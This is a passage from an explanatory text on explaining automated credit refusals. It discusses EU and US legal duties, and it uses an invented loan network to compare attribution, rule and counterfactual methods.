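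A consumer may never need this letter, because Article 86(3) applies the right only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, but Górski concludes that the consumer credit directive displaces the right entirely for credit scores. The text he prints is slightly less absolute, since Article 86 gives way only "to the extent" that another law provides the same right. Still, an explanation of the automated processing and its effects on the decision would cover most of what Article 86 requires. The article might matter more to self-employed people who borrow for their business, since they may not count as consumers. Anyone relying on it would need to check its starting date in the Act as amended in July 2026, because a delay to the duties for high-risk systems wouldn't automatically delay this right.

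### Whether current methods can meet these duties

India has a rule similar to the American one. Its central bank requires lenders to state in writing their main reasons for refusing a loan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers what a bank should write if its model combines several hundred decision trees. The bank could name the input that an approximation of the model ranks highest, name the change that would have reversed the decision, or send a sentence that a loan officer writes afterwards. A bank that uses a deep network has the same options, and each has critics.

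Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to produce the ranked reasons. Their procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference case among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues tested this approach against Regulation B with an invented applicant. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a letter with two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit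 use would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter. The applicant would have no reason to check the lender's figure for credit use, even if it was wrong.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter, although together they caused the whole penalty. Regulation B requires the actual principal reasons but has no rule for dividing a joint effect among factors, and its purposes give only partial guidance. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of teaching applicants where they fell short favors comparing them with someone who only just qualified. By that argument, the invented loan's reference case, which scores 50, is too far above the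 threshold of 30.

Computation is a further difficulty with deep networks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that Shapley values can be calculated quickly and exactly for models made of decision trees, but that the calculation takes a lot of computing for other models. Lenders that use networks therefore often have to estimate the values, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that estimates can be less faithful. If the inputs are grouped into ten factors, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of combining the applicant's factors with those of the reference case, and a network can score them all. So the amount of computing is a weaker objection to this method than the choice of how to divide joint effects.

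Counterfactuals avoid that choice, but they are less stable. Sovrano and colleagues rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties taken from earlier research and matched to the AI Act's requirements. DiCE, which searches for small changes to the inputs that would reverse a decision, got 5 for naming only inputs that matter and 1 for stability, partly because its search starts from random points. Two nearly identical applicants could therefore receive different advice. SHAP got 4 for stability and LIME got 1. These scores are informed opinions. The team asked ChatGPT for first estimates, revised all of them after reading the literature, and cautions that a high score doesn't prove compliance. An unstable counterfactual can still be true, and the lender can check a claim such as "we would have approved you with a debt of 10,000 euros" by running the network once with the new figure,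 however many layers it has.

Górski objects to relying on technical methods at all. He describes research in which lawyers were shown the passages of a text that had most influenced a model and didn't know what to make of them. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed legal experts a SHAP chart for a refused credit application, in which the inputs lower the score for "good credit" from an average of 0.7 to 0.32. Such a chart shows how much each input counted, but not what would have changed the outcome. Górski wants lenders to justify a refusal as a court justifies a judgment, with the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them. He argues that nobody expects a judge to describe which neurons fired, but that a judge who consults an expert can't just report that the expert decided.

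Such a justification would be much easier to read and to dispute, but it could be reasonable and still have nothing to do with what the model did. US law requires the actual reasons and the CJEU requires the principles actually applied, so a sensible argument that a loan officer composes after the fact would satisfy neither. Górski's proposal seems best as an addition to a faithful account of the model, which is the harder of the two to produce for a deep network. The invented lender could state its principles in two sentences because its model has two hidden units. A network with millions of weights may have no principles that anyone can state briefly and accurately, and even a reliable counterfactual describes only one point at which the decision changes.

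*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching to each explanation a card that states its limitations, and suggests this could help with Article 86. The borrower's card might warn that the listed reasons depend on which approved applicant the lender chose for comparison. The borrower or their lawyer would then at least have a reason to ask who that applicant was.

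## Measuring how much each input counted

Before a lender can pick the main reasons for a refusal, it has to calculate an attribution for each input. In the invented loan example, the refused applicant (I = 3, D = 4, Y = 3) scored 0 and the approved reference case (I = 4, D = 1, Y = 5) scored 50. The usual aim is to divide the difference of −50 points among income, debt and years in the job.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a mathematical survey of attribution methods, argues that all of them rest on assumptions and that researchers should report these along with the numbers. In the formulas that follow, f is the network's score, x is the refused application, r is the reference case, and xᵢ and rᵢ are their values for input i.

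### Gradients and single replacements

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one input changes very slightly and the others stay the same:

Gradient for input i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The backward pass that training uses to adjust the weights can also compute the score's gradient for each input, which is the rate at which the score changes as that input changes. Both hidden units output 0 for the refused applicant, and a very small change to any input leaves them at 0. The gradients for income, debt and years are therefore 0, 0 and 0. These values are correct, but a borrower who read them as an explanation would conclude that nothing in the application mattered. At the reference case, the gradients are 10, −15 and 5, so the network does respond to all three inputs, but not to very small changes in this applicant's.

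A simple alternative is to restore one input to its reference value and see what happens:

Attribution for input i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by rᵢ)

Raising income from 3 to 4 leaves the score at 0. Cutting debt from 4 to 1 raises it by 30, and raising years from 3 to 5 raises it by 5. The attributions are therefore 0, −30 and −5. Anyone who can run the network can check them, but they add up to −35, not −50. The other 15 points appear only when inputs change together. With debt at 1, the higher income adds 10 points instead of 0, and the two extra years add 10 instead of 5.

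### LIME

To find its linear formula for one case, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs them through the network and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then chooses the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

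The result for the loan depends on how LIME alters and weights the copies. If it adds small random amounts that never lift income or years above debt, every copy scores 0 and every attribution is 0. LIME can also switch inputs between their actual and reference values, which gives eight combinations. If only the original and the three copies with a single replaced input have weight, the attributions are 0, −30 and −5, the same as for single replacements. If all eight combinations have equal weight and there is no penalty, the attributions are −5, −37.5 and −7.5. A lender that reports only that it "used LIME" could have obtained any of these results.

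### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. For an attribution, the inputs are the players. We start from the reference case, switch the inputs to the applicant's values one after another, and record how much the score changes at each switch. Since the changes depend on the order, we average them over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

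The sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't include i. Here d is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, switch before i.

With three inputs there are six orders. For debt, the calculation is:

| Order of switching | Score before debt switches | Score after | Change |
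|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, income, years | 50 | 5 | −45 |
| Debt, years, income | 50 | 5 | −45 |
| Income, debt, years | 40 | 5 | −35 |
| Years, debt, income | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| Income, years, debt | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Years, income, debt | 30 | 0 | −30 |

The changes add up to −225, and a sixth of that is −37.5. The same procedure gives −5 for income and −7.5 for years, and the three values add up to −50.

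In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Two inputs that always have the same effect get the same share. An input that never changes the score gets nothing. And if a model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs. The proof takes the function v as given, however, so it doesn't determine which reference case a lender should use.

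SHAP, the popular tool, includes several ways to calculate or estimate these values. One of them, KernelSHAP, fits a linear formula as LIME does, but without a penalty and with weights that make the exact solution equal to the Shapley values. If k of the d inputs have their actual values, the weight of that combination is

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from d. The formula must also match the network exactly at the reference case and at the applicant.

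### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also start from the reference case, but all the inputs move towards the applicant's values together, in a straight line. The method averages each input's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the input's total change:

Attribution for input i = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

In the loan example, α runs from 0 at the reference case to 1 at the refused applicant. Income is 4 − α, debt is 1 + 3α and years are 5 − 2α. Income exceeds debt for the first three quarters of the line, and years exceed debt for the first four fifths. The attributions are therefore:

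- Income: −1 · 10 · 0.75 = −7.5
- Debt: 3 · (−10 · 0.75 − 5 · 0.8) = −34.5
- Years: −2 · 5 · 0.8 = −8

These also add up to −50. Income gets a larger share of the drop than it did with the Shapley value because its gradient is 10 along three quarters of the line, whereas switching income lowers the score in only half of the six orders.

### What the calculations cost

The loan network is small enough that computing time doesn't matter. Suppose instead that a large network has 20 inputs and that each forward or backward pass takes a hundredth of a second.

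| Method | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.02 seconds |
| Single replacements | 21 forward | 0.21 seconds |
| LIME with 500 copies | 500 forward | 5 seconds |
| Shapley values, exact | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 forward | About 3 hours |
| Shapley values, estimated from 500 combinations | 500 forward | 5 seconds |
| Integrated gradients in 20 to 300 steps | 20 to 300 forward, the same number backward | 0.4 to 6 seconds |

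Running many copies in parallel would shorten these times, but the time for the exact Shapley calculation doubles with every extra input. With 30 inputs it would take about four months. Sampling avoids this doubling but adds random error, and halving that error takes about four times as many samples. SHAP also commonly averages over many reference cases. With 100 of them, the 5-second estimate would take more than 8 minutes.

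Computing the gradient takes about the same amount of work for 20 inputs as for 50,000 pixels, which helps explain why it is popular for images. But gradients and integrated gradients need access to the inside of the network. A lender that buys scores from an outside agency may have to use methods that need only the outputs.

### How the reference case changes the reasons

So far the comparison has been with an approved applicant who scored 50. Suppose the lender instead uses an applicant with I = 3, D = 2 and Y = 4, who scores 10 · 1 + 5 · 2 = 20. The Shapley values for the refused applicant are now 0 for income, −17.5 for debt and −2.5 for years. Income is no longer a reason, because both applicants earn the same.

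The network and the refused application haven't changed, and both sets of numbers are correct, but each explains the gap between the applicant's score and that of a different reference case. The new reference case also falls short of the 30 points needed for approval, so the comparison shows why one refused applicant scored less than another. If the lender instead chose a reference case that only just qualified, such as I = 3, D = 1 and Y = 3, debt would account for the entire difference of −30.

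### When methods disagree

People often run several methods on the same prediction and get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, of whom 21 (84%) had often seen methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all accepted that the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They were more concerned when methods disagreed about the top inputs, their order or their signs.

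The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, news articles and photographs. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the inputs in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. For a network trained on the records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for at least several defendants. On news articles, LIME's correlations with other methods were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's between 0.2 and 0.4. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole regions of the image. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored individual pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

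In a separate online survey, 14 participants who said they encountered such conflicts at work described how they deal with them. Seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, five didn't know what to do, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper combines the first two groups and reports that 86% of responses described an arbitrary habit or no solution. The group is too small for a reliable percentage, but the replies suggest that there was no accepted procedure.

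One response is that the methods measure different things. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, sort them into four groups. The first, plain gradients, measures sensitivity to small changes. The second measures effects relative to a fixed reference point, usually zero. The third, which includes integrated gradients, lets the user choose the reference point. The fourth approximates Shapley values by averaging over many reference points.

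To test the methods, Koenen and Wright trained networks on artificial data in which they knew each input's true effect. The Shapley-based methods and integrated gradients with average values as the reference case gave results that correlated strongly with the true effects. Plain gradients did badly at this but were very good at separating inputs that mattered from inputs that didn't. Koenen and Wright conclude that most disagreement comes from different reference values.

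Their artificial data had no correlated inputs and no interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. The loan network depends almost entirely on interactions. Even with the same reference case, one method gives income a score of −5 and another gives it −7.5, so agreeing on a reference case wouldn't remove every disagreement between methods.

Sarpong and Commey attribute such conflicts more broadly to all the choices behind each method. They propose a ten-item checklist for reports that includes the output being explained, the reference case, the treatment of absent inputs, the number of samples and the method's known weaknesses. If two methods differ on these points, a reader can learn little about the model from their disagreement. The checklist would make the lender's calculations easier to reproduce, but it wouldn't help the lender decide which question the borrower's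 letter should answer.

Another approach is to change the network so that the methods agree. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a training penalty for disagreement between gradients and integrated gradients. On housing data, the share of input pairs that SmoothGrad and LIME put in the same order rose from 56% to 79%, although neither method was part of the penalty. On electricity data, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The penalty probably works by making the network behave more like a linear formula, which would be a real simplification. But agreement alone doesn't show that the attributions are faithful, since two methods can be wrong in the same way.

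### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a broad class of models, using the number assigned to an input to infer how changing that input would affect the decision can be no better than guessing. For example, a borrower who sees a negative number for income may be wrong to conclude that earning more would help.

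The theorem concerns how the output changes when input j moves by up to δ from its actual value and all other inputs stay fixed. A reader wants to decide between two patterns, g₀ and g₁, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". The reader sees only the attributions and can use any rule to choose, including a random one. Specificity is the lowest probability that the reader chooses g₀, across all models in the class that follow g₀. Sensitivity is defined the same way for g₁.

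The theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the reference cases.
- The method is linear: if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution is the one its own function would get alone.
- The range from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ lies inside a wider open interval of possible values, and the reference cases have a positive probability of falling in the part of that interval outside the narrow range.
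- For both patterns, the class contains every model that follows the pattern whenever input j is in the narrow range, whatever the other inputs are, and that is piecewise linear with two pieces everywhere else.

Under these conditions, for any case, input, δ and reference distribution that satisfy them,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves equality, with both at 0.5. Shapley values and integrated gradients are complete and linear. Networks of moderate size can usually represent the models in the last condition.

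The proof constructs two models with the same attribution and opposite behaviour. Suppose, for example, two lenders look only at income, and both give 0 points at I = 3 and 10 points at the reference case, I = 4. Any complete method must attribute −10 to income at both lenders. At the first lender, the score rises steadily between the two incomes. At the second, it falls by 2 points between I = 3 and I = 3.2 before climbing to 10. A raise of 1,000 euros would therefore help the applicant at the first lender and hurt them at the second, even though the attributions are identical.

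The loan network has milder versions of the same problem. Income has a Shapley value of −5, although raising it by 10,000 euros would change nothing. With the other reference case, income has a Shapley value of 0, although an income of 70,000 euros would be enough for approval.

The theorem describes the worst case. It doesn't apply to someone who knows that the model is linear, for example, and trained networks may behave better than the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular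 data, but no method did well on the images.

Their alternative is to run the model many times and look at its outputs. They consider a model that has ten inputs and whose output can't change faster than its inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the inputs for which a 5% change moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms. At a hundredth of a second per run, that takes a little over three minutes. Answering a borrower's question about one particular change still takes only one run.

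### Inputs that are related

Replacing a single input and calculating Shapley values in the usual way both combine data from different people. If a lender also recorded age, the calculation might include a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The network was not trained on any such applicant, so its score for one may be meaningless.

One alternative is to define v(S) as the average score of people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in S. This avoids scoring people who could not exist, but it changes what the attribution means. Suppose the network ignores age but uses time in job, which tends to be longer for older applicants. The usual calculation gives age 0, while averaging over similar people gives it a share because age helps predict the score. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers still disagree about which version is better, and that these averages are hard to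 estimate when there are many inputs. The usual calculation seems more suitable for a refusal letter, since changing the recorded age would not change the score. An auditor looking for indirect age discrimination might learn more from the other version.

Attributions can also mislead when a model uses one input only to correct another. Suppose recorded income includes one-off bonuses that are unrelated to whether people repay, and a separate column lists the bonus. A good model would subtract the bonus from income. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values, LIME, gradients and integrated gradients all give weight to such inputs, even when these have no statistical association with the outcome. The weights describe the model fairly, since it does use the bonus, but a reader could wrongly take them as evidence about who repays their loans.

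### Heat maps and randomisation checks

For an image, each pixel is an input, and software usually displays the attributions as a heat map. Plain gradients tend to produce speckled maps, so SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM, another common method, uses the last layer of the network that preserves spatial position. It weights each of that layer's internal maps by its average gradient, adds them up and sets negative values to zero. The resulting heat map is smoother than a plain gradient map but much coarser than the original image.

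Integrated gradients also depends on the reference case, and many implementations use a black image. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − rᵢ, so every black pixel gets an attribution of 0. Even if a network recognised a black cat entirely by its fur, the map would leave the fur blank. Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image instead.

Even a good map shows only which parts of the input the network used. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart traces, gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, one of the bumps in each heartbeat. The network might be responding to its height, its shape or the time between it and an earlier part of the beat, and a doctor would interpret these differently. The study also compared networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. All were accurate, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Some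 of the disagreement may reflect real differences, since equally accurate networks can rely on different evidence. Even so, the low correlation is a reason not to treat one network's map as a discovery about hearts.

A heat map can also look convincing without depending on the network. Randomisation checks test for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones or by training the network on shuffled labels. In both cases the map should change substantially. According to Sarpong and Commey, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients passed in the best-known experiments, but guided backpropagation, which suppresses negative signals in the backward pass, failed. Its maps looked much the same when the network had random weights, probably because the method mostly traces features of the image.

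Passing is a minimum requirement, and a method that passes can still give poor explanations. Whoever controls a model can also make its attributions misleading.

### Testing faithfulness without people

The most common automatic tests of faithfulness are deletion and insertion. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked inputs first, and the score for the predicted class should fall quickly if the ranking is faithful. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the highest-ranked parts first, and the score should rise quickly. Researchers summarise each test by the area under the score curve.

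We can apply a similar test to the loan by restoring inputs to their reference values in order of importance. Shapley values, integrated gradients and single replacements all rank debt first, years second and income third. Restoring the inputs in that order raises the score from 0 to 30, then 40, then 50. In the reverse order, the score stays at 0, then rises to 5 and then 50. The test correctly ranks the first order higher, but it can't distinguish between the three methods because it uses only their rankings.

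Other tests check different things. Shanklin and colleagues compare three of them:

- Sufficiency measures how much the model's confidence falls if only the selected inputs remain. A small fall is good.
- Comprehensiveness measures how much it falls if the selected inputs are removed. A large fall is good.
- Infidelity uses the attributions to predict how the output will respond to a set of changes, and averages the squared errors. A low result is good.

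They show that any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, if a film review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and either word is enough for a negative verdict, then "terrible" alone is sufficient but not comprehensive. For the refused loan, gradients of 0, 0 and 0 have a perfect infidelity score if all the changes are tiny. But if debt is cut from 4 to 1, they predict no effect, while the score rises by 30.

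Deletion and insertion scores also depend on what replaces the removed parts. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image network. The methods' deletion ranking changed considerably depending on whether pixels were replaced with zeros, averages, noise or other values. The paper also proved that this happens even for linear models. For example, a model might compute 2a + 5b for an input of a = 10 and b = 1. Replacing a with zero lowers the output by 20, and replacing b with zero lowers it by 5, so a ranks higher. Adding the same amount of noise to each changes the output more through b, so b ranks higher.

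Insertion rankings were steadier, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike those the network was trained on. The methods that scored well may simply have been those that made the image look normal again soonest. None of the usual replacement values both removed the information and kept the images realistic.

Retraining the network on images with the highly ranked inputs removed addresses the problem of unrealistic images, because the new network has learned from similar ones. If its accuracy falls sharply, the removed inputs were important. However, retraining takes a lot of computation, and the retrained network is not the one that made the decision.

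A 2025 review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI): from inherent explainability to large language models*, found that retraining, insertion and deletion tests ranked methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heat map that scored higher than leading methods on existing tests. A high score on those tests is therefore weak evidence for a method.

These tests were still in common use in 2026. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores methods on 1,000 images by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, and also measures how the result varies with the replacement used. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average and blurred replacements. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but it can't correct a fault that all three replacements share. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions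 with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tests attributions for language models by removing the text 5% at a time and measuring how likely the model's answer is to flip.

More direct tests have produced discouraging results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with the features' SHAP values. The correlation was about 0.26 for the size of the effect in the simpler of two set-ups, and it was indistinguishable from zero for the direction of the effect.

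*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes addressing the problem during training. Under its definition, attributions are faithful only if they predict the effects of specified changes within a stated margin and the model was trained to handle such changes. For example, a model often trained on text with missing words can give a meaningful answer when a test removes some. This seems promising for new models, but it doesn't help a lender whose network is already in use.

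Researchers can also test an attribution method against a known answer. They add a tell-tale word to the training texts, confirm that the model has learned to rely on it, and check whether the method ranks that word near the top. This provides a known answer only for the kind of shortcut they planted.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that whoever evaluates an explanation must justify which comparisons to make, what counts as agreement and how to combine the results. They don't expect a single correct test. The loan example shows how much the choice of comparisons matters. The refused application and the reference case can be mixed in eight ways, and each set of attributions predicts a score for every mixture. Across all eight, the Shapley values are wrong by at most 7.5 points, integrated gradients by 10.5 and single replacements by 15. If we test only the three mixtures in which one of the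 applicant's inputs is restored, single replacements are exactly right and the Shapley values are still wrong by up to 7.5 points.

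## Reducing the result to reasons, rules or advice

Attributions for a network with several hundred inputs would fill pages, and most borrowers couldn't do much even with the three numbers from the invented loan. The lender needs a shorter explanation. It can list the main reasons, state a rule, describe the case in familiar concepts, point to similar cases, or name a change that would have led to approval. Each form leaves out different information, so the lender's choice determines what the borrower won't learn.

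### Ranked reasons and rules

The refused applicant (I = 3, D = 4, Y = 3) had Shapley values of −37.5 for debt, −7.5 for years in the job and −5 for income. A ranked list reduces these to "debt, time in the job, income". Readers can no longer see that debt makes up three quarters of the gap, that the other two values are close, or which reference case the lender used. The order varies less between methods than the numbers do, though, since integrated gradients and single replacements produce the same order.

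The applicant can learn from a rule, but not from a list, how much debt is too much, because a rule can include a threshold. "We refuse applicants who owe more than 10,000 euros" is true of everyone with this applicant's income and time in the job, but it can be wrong about other people. Someone with an income of 20,000 euros, a debt of 10,000 and two years in the job (I = 2, D = 1, Y = 2) is within the limit but scores 15 and gets no loan. Someone who earns 80,000, owes 20,000 and has three years in the job (I = 8, D = 2, Y = 3) exceeds the limit but scores 65 and gets one. The rule would be correct if it began "for people who earn 30,000 euros and have been in their job for three years", but lenders may well leave out such conditions to save space.

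Rules often come from a surrogate, such as a small decision tree fitted to the network's outputs. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, derive them from the network itself. Their method relies on units that compute the function max(0, x), called ReLU. Each unit is either on or off, and while the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network is one linear formula. Each pattern therefore defines a region of cases, with one inequality for each unit. To explain a decision, the method lists the inequalities for the region that contains the case, adds the conditions under which the network's chosen output scores highest, and deletes every inequality that the others already imply.

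For the refused applicant, both units are off, so D is at least as high as I and at least as high as Y. Neither inequality implies the other, and every score in the region they define is 0. The lender can therefore refuse anyone who meets both conditions without departing from the network's decision.

The method in the same paper also answers "why not" questions. It starts in the applicant's region and moves into neighbouring ones, switching one unit at a time, until it finds one where some applicants get the other decision. In the loan example, people in one neighbouring region get the loan if their income exceeds their debt by at least 30,000 euros, and people in the other get it if Y exceeds D by at least six.

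A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ regions. The loan network has four, but a network with 300 units could have about 10⁹⁰. Far fewer occur in practice, and the method avoids listing them all by moving outwards from one case. A harder problem for a lender is the length of the rule. Even one region of a working network may need hundreds of inequalities, each combining many inputs. Woods and colleagues designed the method for networks that control autonomous systems. A safety engineer might put up with a rule that long, but a borrower wouldn't.

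### Named concepts and similar cases

Rules and ranked lists are less useful for images, because nobody can use a threshold for a single pixel. Heat maps show where a network found its evidence but not what it found. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts that already have names to describe that evidence.

One system contains a concept bottleneck, a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept. When it classifies facial expressions, the concepts are small muscle movements. The network first predicts which movements are present, then uses only those predictions to classify the expression. If it outputs "surprised", the reader can learn that it detected raised brows, raised upper eyelids and a dropped jaw, and can check each against the photograph.

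A bottleneck can use only the concepts that its designers thought of and labelled in the training data. The loan network's first hidden unit could be read as "income left after debt", but no loan officer would propose a concept for years minus debt. A lender that wanted named concepts would have to train a different network, and some applicants would get different decisions. The names can also be misleading. If training rewards only the final answer, a unit labelled "jaw drop" may also respond to anything else that helps to predict surprise.

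Zhang and colleagues also turn the concepts into a sketch of the face. The program takes lines from the parts of the photograph that matter to the concepts, then adjusts them until an image-and-text model rates the drawing as close to both the photograph and the predicted label. The researchers call this rationalisation and acknowledge that it uses steps outside the original network. People interpreted the sketches faster than heat maps. But if the network mistakes a yawn for surprise, the adjustment will tend to make the drawing look surprised too, which may make the mistake harder to notice.

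Showing similar past cases avoids the need for names, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. On the raw figures, a natural comparison for the refused applicant is an approved borrower with the same income and time in the job who owes 10,000 euros. Inside the network, however, the applicant is identical to someone who earns 90,000 euros, owes 100,000 and has nine years in the job, because both hidden units output 0 for both people. The applicant would probably find the second comparison absurd, although it is more faithful to how the network reaches its decision.

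Examples also leave readers to work out which shared features mattered. This is manageable with three inputs, but it becomes mostly guesswork with several hundred. Some image classifiers compare parts of a new image with stored parts of training images and base the decision on those comparisons. This gets closer to a real reason, because the examples they show are the ones they used to decide.

### Finding the nearest change

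A counterfactual explanation gives the reader a target but not the reasons for the decision. Any one of three changes would bring the refused applicant to exactly 30 points: cutting the debt to 10,000 euros, raising income to 70,000 euros, or reaching ten years in the job.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the standard way to find such changes in 2017. If x is the refused application and x′ an altered one, the task is to

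minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 30

where d is a measure of distance. A computer can search more easily without a strict limit, so the method minimises

λ · (f(x′) − 30)² + d(x, x′)

and raises λ until the score is close enough to 30. To prevent the choice of units from deciding the result, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / MADᵢ

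The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between people's values and the middle value. Adding up absolute changes tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs, whereas adding up squared changes spreads it out.

The choice of distance determines what advice the borrower gets:

| How the lender measures distance | Nearest approved application |
|---|---|
| Total change, in the formula's units | Debt of 10,000 euros |
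| Square root of the summed squares, in the same units | Debt of 20,700 euros, income of 42,900 euros and 3.6 years in the job |
| Total change, with spreads of 10,000 euros for debt, 20,000 for income and four years for time in the job | Ten years in the job |
| The same, but with a spread of 30,000 euros for income | Income of 70,000 euros |

Every row is a correct solution, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one over another. The last two rows differ only in how widely other people's incomes vary, which does not affect what this applicant can do.

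The search can also fail. Programs usually follow the gradient, but every gradient is 0 at the refused application, so a program that started there would never move. It has to start somewhere else, often at random, as DiCE does.

Later methods add further requirements, such as changing only a few inputs, which they usually encourage with a penalty for each input changed. This would rule out the three modest changes in the second row of the table, although some borrowers might find them easier than paying off 30,000 euros.

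Altered cases should also have realistic values. In image recognition, people often can't tell the original picture from the nearest one that changes a network's answer, because the network has reacted to a faint pattern of pixels. Researchers therefore add a penalty for altered cases that are unlike any in the training data.

The remaining demand is that a person can carry out the change. Software can exclude inputs such as age, or allow time in the job only to increase. But real actions often change several inputs at once. Suppose the applicant pays off 10,000 euros a year while staying in the same job. After t years, D is 4 − t and Y is 3 + t, so once both units are on, the score is

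10 · (t − 1) + 5 · (2t − 1) = 20t − 15

This reaches 30 after two years and three months, when the applicant still owes 17,500 euros. The advice to get down to 10,000 euros was calculated with time in the job fixed at three years, so an applicant who followed it would wait nine months longer than necessary.

Other combinations do harm. If the applicant followed the second row of the table by changing employers to get the higher income, time in the job would fall to zero and the score would be only 22. A distance formula can't account for this unless someone has specified which inputs change together, and for most models nobody has.

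A sensible lender would ask applicants what they could realistically change and search for counterfactuals only among those changes. Otherwise it could offer several counterfactuals and let applicants choose, though this would reveal more of its formula. Either way, the targets hold only for the current model.

### How much a shorter explanation loses

The approximation dilemma, the choice between a simple explanation and an accurate one, is hard to resolve partly because simplicity is hard to measure. As Barredo Arrieta and colleagues point out, one can count the parameters removed when simplifying a model, but one can't measure the simplicity of a picture or a paragraph this way.

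The loan network is small enough that we can measure the loss directly. We invent 1,000 applicants, one for every combination of I, D and Y from 1 to 10. The network approves 357 of them. We can then compare its decisions with those of increasingly long rules.

| Rule for approval | Decisions that match the network's |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 643 |
| Debt is 10,000 euros or less | 719 |
| Income exceeds debt by at least 30,000 euros | 923 |
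| The same, or Y exceeds D by at least 6 | 963 |
| The same, or both I and Y exceed D, and twice the first excess plus the second is at least 6 | 1,000 |

Two rules of about the same length match 719 and 923 decisions, so length isn't the only thing that matters. The table is also some evidence against the claim by Woods and colleagues that simplified copies of a network necessarily perform much worse than the original. Here one condition gets 92% of decisions right, although a network with thousands of units would usually be harder to imitate.

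The 92% agreement overstates how well the 923-match rule reproduces the network's decisions, since refusing everyone would already match 64% of them and the rule wrongly refuses 77 of the 357 people whom the network approves. The rule is also worse than the 719-match rule for our applicant, who has an income of 30,000 euros. To satisfy the 923-match rule, they would have to pay off their entire debt, although the network would accept a debt of 10,000 euros. A surrogate that is more faithful overall can therefore be less faithful for the applicant who receives the letter.

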